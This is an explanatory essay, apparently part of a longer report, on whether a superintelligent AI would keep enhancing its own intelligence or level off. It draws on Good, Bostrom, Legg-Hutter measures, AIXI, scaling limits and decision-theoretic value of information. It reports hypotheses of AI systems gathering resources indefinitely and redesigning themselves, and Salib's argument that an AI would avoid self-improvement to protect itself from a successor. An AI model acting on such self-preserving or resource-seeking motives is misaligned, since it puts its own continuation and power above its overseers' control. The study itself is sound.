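# Would a vastly superhuman intelligence keep seeking more intelligence, or level off?

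## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans, and large groups of them, at nearly every cognitive task. No such mind exists yet, but philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1960s about what one would do with its abilities. Some expect it to redesign itself repeatedly, becoming more intelligent each time, until the laws of physics prevent further gains. Others expect it to stop once it is intelligent enough for its purposes.

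The two camps differ most over a mind that already understands the world it lives in. In *The Myth of Endless Intelligence*, the blogger damianreloaded101 (2026) argues that such a mind would level off. Once a machine predicts its surroundings well enough to get around in them, further intelligence brings smaller and smaller benefits while using more and more energy and making the machine less stable internally, so it might simply stop seeking more. The post offers no evidence for this. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues more carefully for the same view. Extra computing power helps a great deal with chess, coding and proofs, but much less with predicting markets, weather or people, because there is only so much reliable information to reason from.

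On the other side, Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that better thinking tends to improve an agent's decisions, which makes the agent more likely to achieve its goals. Agents with very different goals would therefore all have a reason to want more intelligence. Yampolskiy (2017) writes more bluntly in *The Singularity May Be Near* that if intelligence can be improved, a superintelligent system will improve it.

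The question combines three separate ones: whether more intelligence is possible, whether it would benefit the mind, and whether the mind would want it. Yampolskiy goes directly from saying that more intelligence is possible to saying that the mind would pursue it. The blog post argues that the mind would decide to stop because the benefits would be small. That doesn't follow either, since small benefits can still be worth having if they take little effort to get.

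### Good's argument

The debate goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, this machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

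Good's premises concern what the machine *could* do. The philosopher David Chalmers made this explicit when he restated the argument in *The Singularity* (2010), where he expects a sequence of ever more intelligent machines only "if every machine in turn does what it is capable of". He uses "defeaters" for whatever keeps a system from using its capacity to create intelligent systems. Defeaters can be situational, such as a war that wrecks the laboratories, or motivational, where the system is not inclined to go ahead. If a machine could build a more intelligent one but did not care to, Good's premises about capacity would still hold, but there would be no intelligence explosion.

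Good did not think that a machine's ability determines its aims. Six years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he had described the intelligence explosion and added that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people.

The claim about capacity has critics too. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, objects that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability to do it. He gave the example of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, which had become much better at recognising speech, although human researchers had made every improvement to the method itself. That example is now out of date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists cases in which AI systems found better training algorithms, designed a faster way to multiply matrices and helped write the code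 for their successors. Walsh's distinction still holds, though. Yampolskiy replies that a mind superior to humans in every field is also superior in AI research. This follows from the definition and shows that such a mind would be better than people at looking for improvements, but it doesn't show how many improvements are left to find.

### From resources to the wish for more

Self-enhancement is a mind's deliberate increase of its own cognitive ability, whether by better methods, more hardware or a redesigned successor. (Ord's term "recursive self-improvement" is wider, since it also covers cases where humans still do nearly all the work.) For a mind to keep at it because it pays, four things have to hold:

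1. More resources, such as hardware, energy or time, give it more cognitive ability.
2. More ability leads it to better decisions.
3. Better decisions achieve more of its goals.
4. Because of that, it wants still more ability, and spends resources on getting it.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with another goal. One of Bostrom's examples is a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It would want faster processors, but only because they help it calculate digits. The chain above treats intelligence as an instrumental goal. A mind that wanted intelligence for its own sake wouldn't need the middle steps of the chain, and could go on enhancing itself even if it gained nothing else.

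Growth can stop at any of the four steps, and the stops look quite different from one another.

**Adding resources may stop increasing ability.** The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's case against the intelligence explosion cites a 2022 finding by Thompson and colleagues that exponential improvements in hardware had produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best circuits rose from 3,500 to 114 billion, about 33 million times as many, and nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. How poor these returns look depends partly on how ability is measured. Ord points out that the usual chess rating, Elo, is a logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, so a steady rise in Elo means exponential growth in the odds of beating a given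 opponent.

Hardware is also only one of the inputs. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) combine better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms into "effective compute", which they conservatively estimate grows about tenfold a year. They leave open whether ability will grow in proportion to effective compute or gain only a fixed amount with each tenfold increase. Either way, a mind stuck at this point might badly want more intelligence and have plenty of use for it, but be unable to get it without using too many resources.

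**More ability may stop improving decisions.** Yampolskiy gives the example of checkers, which computer scientists solved in 2007. Once a player has an optimal strategy, more intelligence won't make it play better. More intelligence can also fail to help when decisions are still poor, if improving them takes evidence that the mind can't get by thinking. Heylighen gives the example of predicting crime. Statistics may show roughly where and when crimes are likely, but no system could say which person will commit which crime at which moment, because nobody has minute-by-minute data on people's feelings and circumstances.

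**Better decisions may stop achieving more.** Suppose a mind wants an oak forest. It can choose the soil, seedlings and planting pattern better than any forester, but it still has to wait for the trees to grow. A more intelligent mind would choose slightly better and wait almost as long. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, concedes that gains in intelligence may not always turn into gains in power, even though the site accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that strongly warns of superintelligence. It adds that nothing puts such plateaus near the human level. Genewein and colleagues likewise hold that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and that even progress far beyond the human level would not guarantee a cure for ageing.

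**A mind may not want more intelligence, even when it would help.** Enhancement takes resources, and *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* suggests that a rational agent might do better to pursue its goals directly with the intelligence it has, or to put those resources into something else, such as better sensors. Bostrom expects most agents to want enhancement but accepts that some won't, giving the sea squirt as an example. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Danger can also discourage enhancement. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an improved AI would threaten its unimproved original in the way that superhuman AI threatens humans, so most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to.

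None of these stops implies another. The AI in Salib's argument can improve itself but holds back. Humans are nearly the reverse, since many would like to be cleverer, but Walsh remarks that raising one's IQ is about as slow and painful as it was a century ago. Growth can also stop in one domain and continue in another, as a mind that plays perfect checkers may still have everything to learn about medicine. A stop may be temporary too, because a new kind of chip or a new goal can start growth again. Someone who argues that a superintelligence will level off therefore has to say which step fails, in which domains and for how long. Anyone who argues that it will keep growing has to defend all four steps or suppose that it wants intelligence for its own sake.

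### Intelligence, and two ways of understanding a world

Intelligence here means the ability to achieve goals across many environments. This wording follows Legg and Hutter's *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), where they derived it from a collection of psychologists' definitions and then expressed it mathematically. They say that intelligence is not the ability to deal with "one fixed and known environment", because learning and adapting matter only where there are surprises.

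That clause complicates the present question. A mind that has come to understand its world is close to being in a fixed and known environment. It could become more intelligent in Legg and Hutter's sense by getting better at handling worlds it will never meet, without doing any better in its own. So whether it could be more intelligent and whether more intelligence would help it in its own world can have different answers, even before we consider the resources required or what the mind wants.

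Definitions of intelligence differ. Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which is close to Legg and Hutter's sense. François Chollet, as Ord reports, holds that intelligence is about learning efficiently, so it should be measured as capability per unit of input, such as data or computing time. On that view, a machine that doubles its hardware and does twice as much has not become more intelligent. *Universal Intelligence (2007)*, the longer paper that followed Legg and Hutter's report, takes the opposite view and calls the addition of resource limits to the definition "either superfluous, or wrong". For a mind deciding whether to acquire more hardware, what it can do with the hardware matters far more than whether the gain is called intelligence, so this report defines intelligence by what a mind can do.

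Genewein and colleagues give a usable threshold for superintelligence. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. It must also do this across virtually all fields, which rules out AlphaGo, a program that was superhuman only at the game of Go. Chalmers requires a system to be at least as far above the most intelligent human in intelligence as that human is above a mouse.

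"Understanding the environment" is the most ambiguous of the terms, because it can mean knowing the rules or knowing what follows from them. A beginner can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon. After that, watching more games teaches the beginner nothing new about how the pieces may move, but the beginner still doesn't know the best move in most positions. The rules already determine that move, but finding it takes thought.

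From here on, understanding the environment means having a model of the world that further observation would hardly improve. An agent with such a model may not have worked out everything that follows from it. This is why decision theorists can separate the value of information from the value of computation. The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before it decides, and the value of computation is how much better it expects to do by thinking longer about what it already knows.

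Heylighen's argument looks different once the two senses are separated. He attributes diminishing returns to a shortage of reliable data, and a mind that has learned all it can from observation has exhausted that source. But he grants that more computing helps greatly in areas such as proofs and chess, where the rules are known but their consequences are not. Such a mind could still have most of its deductions left to make. In the blog post, it is unclear whether having enough "predictive power" to navigate the world means having no more to learn from observation or no more to deduce.

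### Diminishing returns and saturation

People who expect levelling off often say that intelligence has diminishing returns. They may well be right, and it may not get them what they want. Returns diminish when each further unit adds less than the one before. Saturation is a stronger condition: the total approaches a ceiling that no further amount will pass. Two sums show the difference:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ...

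1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...

In both sums, each term is smaller than the last. The first sum, the harmonic series, still grows without limit, because its terms from 1/3 onward can be split into endlessly many groups that each add up to more than 1/2. The first group is 1/3 and 1/4, which are each at least 1/4. The next four terms are each at least 1/8, and the eight after them are each at least 1/16. Each group needs twice as many terms as the last. In the second sum, each term covers half the remaining distance to 2, so the total gets as close to 2 as anyone likes but never passes it.

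| Terms added | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... | 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.93 | 1.998 |
| 100 | 5.19 | just under 2 |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | just under 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.39 | just under 2 |

Walsh used the halving sum to argue that if each generation of an AI improves by half as much as the previous one did, the system can improve itself forever without exceeding double its original intelligence. Yampolskiy replied with the harmonic series, which shows that returns can diminish while the total still goes to infinity. Each is correct about his series, but neither gives evidence that minds follow it. Past progress won't settle the choice either, because any finite run of shrinking gains could continue towards a finite total or an infinite one.

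A ceiling is also different from a reason to stop. Suppose each step of self-enhancement uses resources that a mind values as much as a gain of 0.01. On the harmonic schedule, the hundredth step only breaks even, so a mind that weighs gains against resources stops there, at about 5.19, even though the schedule has no ceiling. On the halving schedule, it stops after seven steps, at 1.98. If the steps used no resources, it would have a reason to continue forever on both schedules, even though all the gains left after seven steps of the halving schedule total less than 0.02. Bostrom similarly argues that a mind might keep gathering resources indefinitely, despite steeply declining returns, if doing so takes less and less effort.

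Whether a total has a ceiling can depend on how one measures it. Ord compares two measures of the same system: the share of answers it gets right and the average time it runs before making a mistake. As the system approaches perfection, the share of right answers approaches 100 percent, while the time between mistakes grows without limit. A rise from 99 to 99.9 percent is small on the first measure, but it means a tenth as many mistakes. For a mind whose plans take a thousand steps, where a mistake at any step can ruin the whole plan, that rise takes it from almost always failing to succeeding about one time in three.

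## Whether intelligence has an upper limit

The best-known mathematical measure of intelligence has an upper limit. Legg and Hutter turned their definition of intelligence into a score for any agent, including people, chess programs and machines that nobody could ever build. One of those impossible machines has the highest score. The limit's relevance to real minds depends on how the score works.

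### The Legg-Hutter measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. An environment can be anything from a guessing game to a whole world, as long as a computer could simulate it, chance events included. The rewards in any one environment never add up to more than 1. An agent's intelligence is then

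Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all computable environments. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth. The weighting is a form of Occam's razor, in that an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in should favour simple explanations of what it has seen.

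The score favours systems that do well in many environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores lower than a crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have worked and usually repeats the best one. This is because Deep Blue excels in one fairly complex environment but fails in nearly all the others, including very simple ones.

The weights add up to no more than 1, and so do the rewards in each environment, so no agent can score above 1. No agent can reach 1 either, because the actions that earn full reward differ between environments. In one environment, turning left at the start brings full reward and turning right brings nothing. In another, the reverse is true, and the agent has to turn before it knows which one it is in. Chance also lowers the maximum. If the task is to guess how many heads two fair coins will show, even the best strategy, which is always to guess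 one, is right only half the time.

The agent with the highest score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. At each step, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, weights each by its simplicity, works through all the possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can work out K for every environment. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that ordinary programs can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, for example by storing its first moves in a very long table. But no program equals that score, so there is always another program that scores higher and no program is the most intelligent, although the room left for improvement keeps shrinking. A best program exists only when memory is limited to a fixed amount, because only finitely many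 programs fit in it.

The maximum score of 1 is partly a convention, because Legg and Hutter capped the rewards to keep the sums finite. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) points out that replacing a score I with 1/(1−I) makes the maximum infinite. Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000. He finds the original scale more plausible, but allows that in a society of nearly perfect agents, a tiny lead might decide who survives. However, rescaling the scores doesn't change the order of the agents, so none would rank above AIXI.

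### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer it runs on, so K depends on the reference machine, the imaginary computer whose programs are measured. For many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters, because any universal computer can run another's programs using a translator of fixed length. Switching between universal computers therefore changes K by at most a constant, and a predictor with a badly chosen machine makes only a limited number of extra mistakes.

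An agent that acts may never recover from a bad starting belief. Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine that makes AIXI start out, say, 99 percent sure that it will never get reward again if it departs from some fixed routine. As long as AIXI follows the routine, everything it sees fits this belief exactly as well as it fits a harmless world, so its confidence never changes. It will keep to the routine as long as it expects at least one percent of the maximum reward from doing so. If the routine is a bad one, this AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum intelligence when measured with the original reference machine. When measured with some reference machines, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy possible.

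Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but nobody has found a natural one to replace them. Leike and Hutter's result means that intelligence still has a maximum for each choice of machine, but there is no objective answer to which agent reaches that maximum or how far below it a given mind is.

The objection has less force against a mind that knows which of the computable environments it is in, because the best policy for one known environment doesn't depend on any reference machine. But good predictions alone don't show that a mind has this knowledge. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, and need not learn what other actions would have done. The frightened AIXI above may correctly predict the results of everything it does and still be completely wrong about the alternatives.

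### Speed, and the distance above humans

Hutter treats speed as separate from intelligence, so an upper limit on intelligence would not limit speed. If an agent and its environment both run twice as fast, their interaction does not change. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation. This should improve its decisions, though perhaps only up to a point, because an agent can extract only so much from limited information. He argues that minds at the upper limit can differ only in their speed and the information available to them.

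No one knows how far humans are below the bound. Hutter doubts that people are already near-optimal at achieving their goals, but he can't rule it out. He sees no good reason to place humans near the top. People are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, in ways that speed alone doesn't explain, and he finds it plausible that the series continues beyond humans.

Genewein and colleagues, whose authors at Google DeepMind include both Legg and Hutter, conclude that AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, "at least" when one considers groups of AI systems working together. Their reasons are mostly about hardware. A digital mind can run faster on better chips, hold far more in working memory, make exact copies of itself along with everything it has learned, and pool the experience of those copies. Each of these advantages grows with computing power, and biological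 brains can't follow. They also list limits that would bind any superintelligence:

| Limit | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Physics | Signals faster than light, erasing information without using energy, and unlimited computing speed or storage in a finite space with finite energy |
| Real time | Early results from experiments that no simulation can replace |
| Manipulation of matter | Building things instantly, or arranging matter in ways that need more space or energy than there is |
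| Ignorance | Perfect prediction and control from incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements |
| Computational complexity | Fast exact answers to every problem, although approximate answers are often much easier to find |
| Logic | A program that can tell of every program whether it will ever stop, or a consistent set of axioms that proves every truth of arithmetic |

Several of these limits already constrain humans. Most of the others are far beyond what existing machines can reach. For example, the physicist Hans Bremermann's limit on computing speed is about 10^50 bits per second per kilogram. The table therefore supports the view that a superintelligence would have limits, but it doesn't show where it would stop. Genewein and colleagues likewise don't think the limits settle whether such a system could, for example, simulate a full human brain.

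### Chollet's ball

The AI researcher François Chollet argues that the ceiling is much closer. In posts from March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith quotes in his blog Noahpinion, Chollet describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The ratio is how efficiently a mind learns from experience. He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, rather than a tower taller, because once the ball is nearly round, further improvement is marginal. Chollet thinks intelligent humans are not quite at the bound. Machines will have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he thinks people can mostly get these advantages through external tools.

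An optimum exists in theory. The theoretical agent AIXI predicts using Solomonoff induction, which weighs every computable explanation of the data by its simplicity. Genewein and colleagues note that no method makes fewer mistakes when averaged over all computable environments. But the existence of a theoretical optimum doesn't show that human minds are close to it.

In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, the blogger Alex Towell accepts that people learn well from few examples. He cites ARC, a set of puzzles that Chollet designed to test this ability. When Towell wrote, people scored about 85 percent on it and AI systems scored much less. These scores compare minds with one another and don't measure how far any of them is from the optimum. The AI systems have also learned from far more data than any person.

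Towell's first objection is that any optimum is relative to a set of problems. Evolution fitted human minds to tracking a few companions, planning a few steps and remembering a few landmarks, so they may be close to optimal at those tasks and poor at others. He bases this on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method beats all others when every possible problem counts equally. This overstates the case, because one method can be best when problems are weighted unequally, as in Legg and Hutter's measure. Leike and Hutter give his objection better support. Solomonoff induction guarantees few mistakes only relative to the length of the shortest program that generates the data, and that length depends on the reference machine. With only a handful of examples, the guarantee may rule nothing out. What counts as learning efficiently from very little data therefore depends heavily on what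 the learner assumed beforehand.

Towell's second objection concerns working memory. A notebook can store 500 variables, but a person can relate only about seven of them at a time. Suppose a lamp is lit exactly when an odd number of 500 switches are on. Someone who looks at any seven switches while the rest vary at random will find no connection with the lamp. Towell's real example is protein folding, in which thousands of parts of a molecule influence one another's positions. Researchers with supercomputers worked on the problem for decades before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes.

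Chollet could answer that tools extend what people can do. A person who knows the rule for the lamp can count the switches one by one, and a person with enough paper could in principle carry out every step of AlphaFold's calculation. But even with paper, the calculation would take far longer than a lifetime, and someone would first have to find the procedure.

Noah Smith makes a related point about groups in Noahpinion. People have to put what they notice into words before others can use it, and some regularities may be too diffuse for that. Smith calls these "cloud laws". His example is language, which AI systems learned to use well even though linguists had never reduced it to simple rules. If many other parts of nature are like this, teams of humans with ordinary computers will not keep up with AI. Smith still thinks Chollet may be right about some abilities. A machine might be far better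 at mathematics than Terence Tao, one of the greatest living mathematicians, but no better than a thoughtful person at choosing where to have lunch.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that intelligence falls on a single scale. They expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. If so, one mind can be at the upper limit of some abilities and far below the limit of others.

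Even if Chollet is right that learning efficiency has a limit and that people are close to it, a mind at that limit could become more capable by running faster and in more copies. A mind that learned no more from each example than a gifted human, but thought a thousand times faster, would do a century of thinking in about five weeks. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, someone who can run one copy of a system today could run ten billion copies ten years from now.

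More speed and more copies would help where the answer follows from known rules or where data is plentiful. But if there are only ten relevant observations, ten billion copies would still have only those ten. Hutter also sees no clear relation between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is. Physics limits speed, memory and copying too, but Chollet's argument gives no reason to think that those limits are near.

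### Ceilings below the highest one

A mind may stop far short of anything AIXI could do. Ord lists the ceilings that an intelligence explosion might run into:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments, can lose a game that is stacked against it, and may find chaotic systems or other agents impossible to predict.
- **Resources.** The solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
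- **The kind of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- **The kind of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may make much poorer use of its computing power than some other design would.
- **Training data.** Some skills need information that nobody has recorded or could easily put into words.
- **The starting point.** Limitations in the first AI of the series may halt the climb before it meets any of the other ceilings.

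Some limits on intelligence are more permanent than others. A superintelligence stuck at the limits of silicon could invent another kind of computer, and one stuck with neural networks could look for a better design, although it might lack the very ability it needs to find one. No invention would get it past the limits of perfect reasoning. It could raise the limit set by its matter and energy by acquiring more of both, but signals would take longer to cross a larger mind. Light takes about a twentieth of a second to travel the Earth's diameter and about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so a mind as large as the galaxy would be more like a scattered civilisation than a single thinker.

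Ord uses the list to warn that an intelligence explosion may end well below perfect rationality or omniscience, and that different explosions may end at different levels. People who write about intelligence explosions sometimes assume, without saying so, that the process ends in one of those perfect states.

### Diminishing returns on which scale?

Whether returns diminish depends on the units. Chess shows how much. On the logarithmic Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 in a decisive game, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten again. Ignoring draws, a player who keeps improving against one fixed opponent looks like this:

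| Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 1,600 | 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% |

If the player gains 400 points a year, the rating rises steadily, the odds of winning rise exponentially, and the share of games won rises by less each year and can never pass 100 percent. The shape of the same player's progress therefore depends on the measure. Ord argues that measures of AI progress in general have this problem, because even people who agree on which of two systems is more intelligent may not agree on how to measure the difference.

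The claim that intelligence has diminishing returns is incomplete until someone specifies what is being measured and against which input. Gains might shrink per dollar spent but grow per year if spending rises fast enough. Some facts don't depend on the scale, such as whether one agent does better than another, or whether any agent could do better than a given agent. Unlimited growth remains unlimited on a logarithmic scale, but it can become limited when converted into a percentage.

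A mind deciding whether to improve itself should measure improvement by how much it values the results. If it only wants to beat the opponent in the table, it has almost nothing to gain once it leads by 1,200 points. If it expects to meet ever stronger opponents, its win rate against that one is a poor guide to the value of further improvement.

### What each further step takes

Even far below the ceiling, a mind could stall if each improvement made the next one too hard. Chalmers's version of the intelligence explosion relies on his "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He says this could fail if each gain is half the previous one, as in Walsh's sum. Gains of 10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, compounded forever, would raise intelligence by only about 21 percent in total.

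Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) frames the question in terms of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much new cognitive ability a mind gains by using its existing ability to improve its hardware or methods of thinking. Part of his evidence comes from human evolution. Human brains are roughly three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and humans have far greater cognitive ability, which suggests that returns did not fall steeply over that range. This evidence doesn't establish that returns stay high far above the human level, or that an AI improving its own design faces the same returns as natural selection did.

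Ord reviews models that turn the question into an equation. If A is a system's ability, they set its rate of growth to

dA/dt = kA^r

where k is a constant and r describes the returns. With r = 1, growth is exponential. With r above 1, the equation reaches infinity in a finite time, which nobody expects of a real system. With r = 0, ability rises in a straight line, and with r = −1 it grows like the square root of time, so that each doubling takes about four times as long as the one before. In one version, r equals 1 + λ − β. The number λ is at most 1 and measures how well extra researchers add to one another's work instead of duplicating it, while β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth faster than exponential requires λ to be larger than β.

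No value of r produces a ceiling. Even the square root of time grows without limit. Anyone who fits this equation to past progress has therefore assumed from the start that ability never levels off completely, and a ceiling has to come in as a separate term. Ord uses the logistic equation as an example:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

K is the ceiling, and the second term reduces the growth rate by the fraction A/K. When ability is a thousandth of the way to the ceiling, growth is 0.1 percent slower than it would be without one. At a tenth of the way it is 10 percent slower, and halfway up it is 50 percent slower. For a system that initially doubles its ability every year, only about three years separate the 10 percent slowdown from the 50 percent one. Before that, the curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth with no ceiling.

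Growth can also slow without a ceiling on ability. Ord stresses that each round of improvement takes time, because training a model or building a chip factory can't become instantaneous. If every round raises ability by a fixed percentage and takes at least some minimum time, ability can grow no faster than exponentially. It would keep rising, but its percentage growth rate would stop increasing.

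Recent evidence about returns comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* points to faster progress at that AI company. This is evidence of high returns only to the extent that AI's help with the research, rather than extra money or hardware, caused the speedup. The speedup may also be limited to some kinds of task. Ord thinks progress might level off in domains that have no automatic way to check answers.

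Faster progress gives almost no information about distant ceilings. If the ceiling were a thousand times above today's systems, the braking term would slow today's growth by only a tenth of a percent, and no measurement of AI progress is nearly precise enough to detect that. Ord makes the same point about explosive growth, which depends on returns over the whole range of ability, not just the part that has been measured. Until progress begins to slow, evidence of a ceiling has to come from its possible causes, such as the physical limits of computers or the amount of data that exists.

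## What more knowledge and more thought are worth to a decision maker

A mind can be far below every limit on intelligence and still gain little by becoming more intelligent. Decision theorists measure the value of further observation or thought by how much it improves an agent's decisions, and they weigh that improvement against the resources it takes.

### The value of information

Suppose an agent must choose an action a without knowing which of several possible states of the world, ω, is the true one. It gives each state a probability p(ω), and U(a, ω) is how good the result would be for it. The best it can expect is

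V(p) = max over a of Σ p(ω) × U(a, ω)

An observation will change its probabilities from p to some new set q. The agent can't know in advance which set, so it averages over the possibilities. The value of information, as De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, defines it, is then

(average of V(q)) − V(p)

For example, suppose an agent faces two equally likely states and must choose between two actions. The action that matches the true state earns 1,000 points and the other earns nothing. An agent that guesses can expect 500 points. If a signal identifies the true state correctly 80 percent of the time, the agent can expect 800 points by following it, so the signal is worth 300 points.

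For an ideal agent acting alone, the value of information is never negative. I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) works through it. An agent that gets the information before acting can pick the best action for each possible result, while an agent that doesn't must pick one action for all of them. The first agent can't expect to do worse, because it could always pick that same action whatever the result. Mathematically, taking the maximum for each result and then adding up never gives a smaller total than adding up over the results for each action and then taking the maximum.

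An observation has no practical value to a decision maker when the same action is best after every possible result. A doctor who would prescribe the same drug whatever a blood test showed gains nothing from the test, even if it is free. This is the clearest formal support for the levelling-off view. Once nothing a mind could observe would change what it does, it has no practical reason to observe more, though it might still do so out of curiosity.

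The proof holds only under certain conditions. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out that observing something must not change it. Lighting a match to check that it is dry, for example, uses it up. The agent must also expect to revise its beliefs properly and then act on them. Bostrom adds that other agents must not be able to see what it knows. Two neighbours can agree to insure each other's houses against fire only as long as neither knows whose house will burn.

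Whether free information is worth having also depends on the theory of choice. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only a closed box, or take both it and a second box that visibly holds $1,000. A good predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Skyrms considers an agent that chooses whichever act would be the best news about the world. This agent would refuse a free look into the closed box, because after looking it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and taking both is evidence that the million isn't there. *Can free evidence be bad?* finds that agents with imprecise beliefs can also have reason to avoid free evidence. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that looking is rational only when it makes the agent's act depend on the answer to a question. None of these exceptions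 gives an agent a reason to seek useless information.

### Ten more signals for ten times the stakes

The agent in the example can buy more signals. Each is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. If the agent follows the majority, it is right about 90 percent of the time with three signals, 94 percent with five and 97 percent with seven. It buys extra signals in pairs because a second or fourth signal can only produce ties. With 1,000 points at stake, the first three extra pairs add 96, 46 and 25 points to its expected score.

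If the agent loses one point for each signal it collects, it should keep collecting signals in pairs until the next pair would add less than two points. The table shows how many signals it should collect in advance for different stakes.

| Points at stake | Signals worth buying | Chance of choosing correctly | Share of the stake spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 96.7% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 15 | 99.6% | 1.5% |
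| 10,000 | 25 | 99.96% | 0.25% |
| 100,000 | 35 | 99.997% | 0.035% |
| 1,000,000 | 43 | 99.9995% | 0.0043% |

Each tenfold rise in the stakes justifies only eight to ten more signals, so a decision ten thousand times as important as the first justifies about six times as many signals.

Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, proved that this pattern is general. For any kind of imperfect signal there is a number ρ between 0 and 1 that measures how hard it is to tell the states apart. After a large number n of signals, the gap between what the agent can expect and what it could expect with perfect knowledge is approximately

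c × ρⁿ / √n

where c depends on the stakes, the agent's starting beliefs and the signal. For a signal that is right 80 percent of the time, ρ is 2 × √(0.8 × 0.2), which is 0.8. Leaving aside the square root, each signal closes a fifth of the remaining gap. The number of signals worth buying therefore grows with the logarithm of the stakes divided by the price. A tenfold rise adds log 10 / log 1.25, or about 10.3 signals, and the square root lowers this slightly. (The exact formula leaves out signals with only two possible outcomes, like these, but the gap shrinks at the same exponential rate.)

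An agent keeps buying signals for longer when each one is less reliable. A tenfold rise in the stakes would justify buying about 113 more signals if each were right 60 percent of the time, but only one or two more if each were right 99 percent of the time. When there are more than two possible states, Moscarini and Smith show that the pair hardest to tell apart determines how many more signals are worth buying. A mind with a great deal of evidence would therefore buy its last signals to tell that pair apart, having settled the other distinctions long before.

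The result assumes independent mistakes, but errors in real evidence are often correlated. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) gives the example of surveys that some people don't answer. If 30 percent don't respond and 60 percent of those who do say yes, the share of everyone surveyed who would say yes could be anywhere from 42 to 72 percent. A larger survey with the same response rate doesn't narrow that range. To narrow it, the agent needs a different kind of evidence or a believable assumption about the people who didn't respond.

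The logarithm also depends on having a limited number of actions and states. Suppose the agent has to set a dial whose correct position could be anywhere on a scale, and it loses the stake multiplied by the square of its error. If each measurement has a typical error of 1, averaging n of them cuts the expected squared error to 1/n. If each measurement also uses up one point, the best number to take is the square root of the stake. For stakes of 10,000 and 1,000,000 points, that is 100 and 1,000 measurements, compared with 25 and 43 for the two-way choice. Returns still diminish and the loss still can't fall below zero, but the agent has much more reason to keep measuring when it needs a precise value than when it faces a simple choice.

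### When a little information is worth nothing

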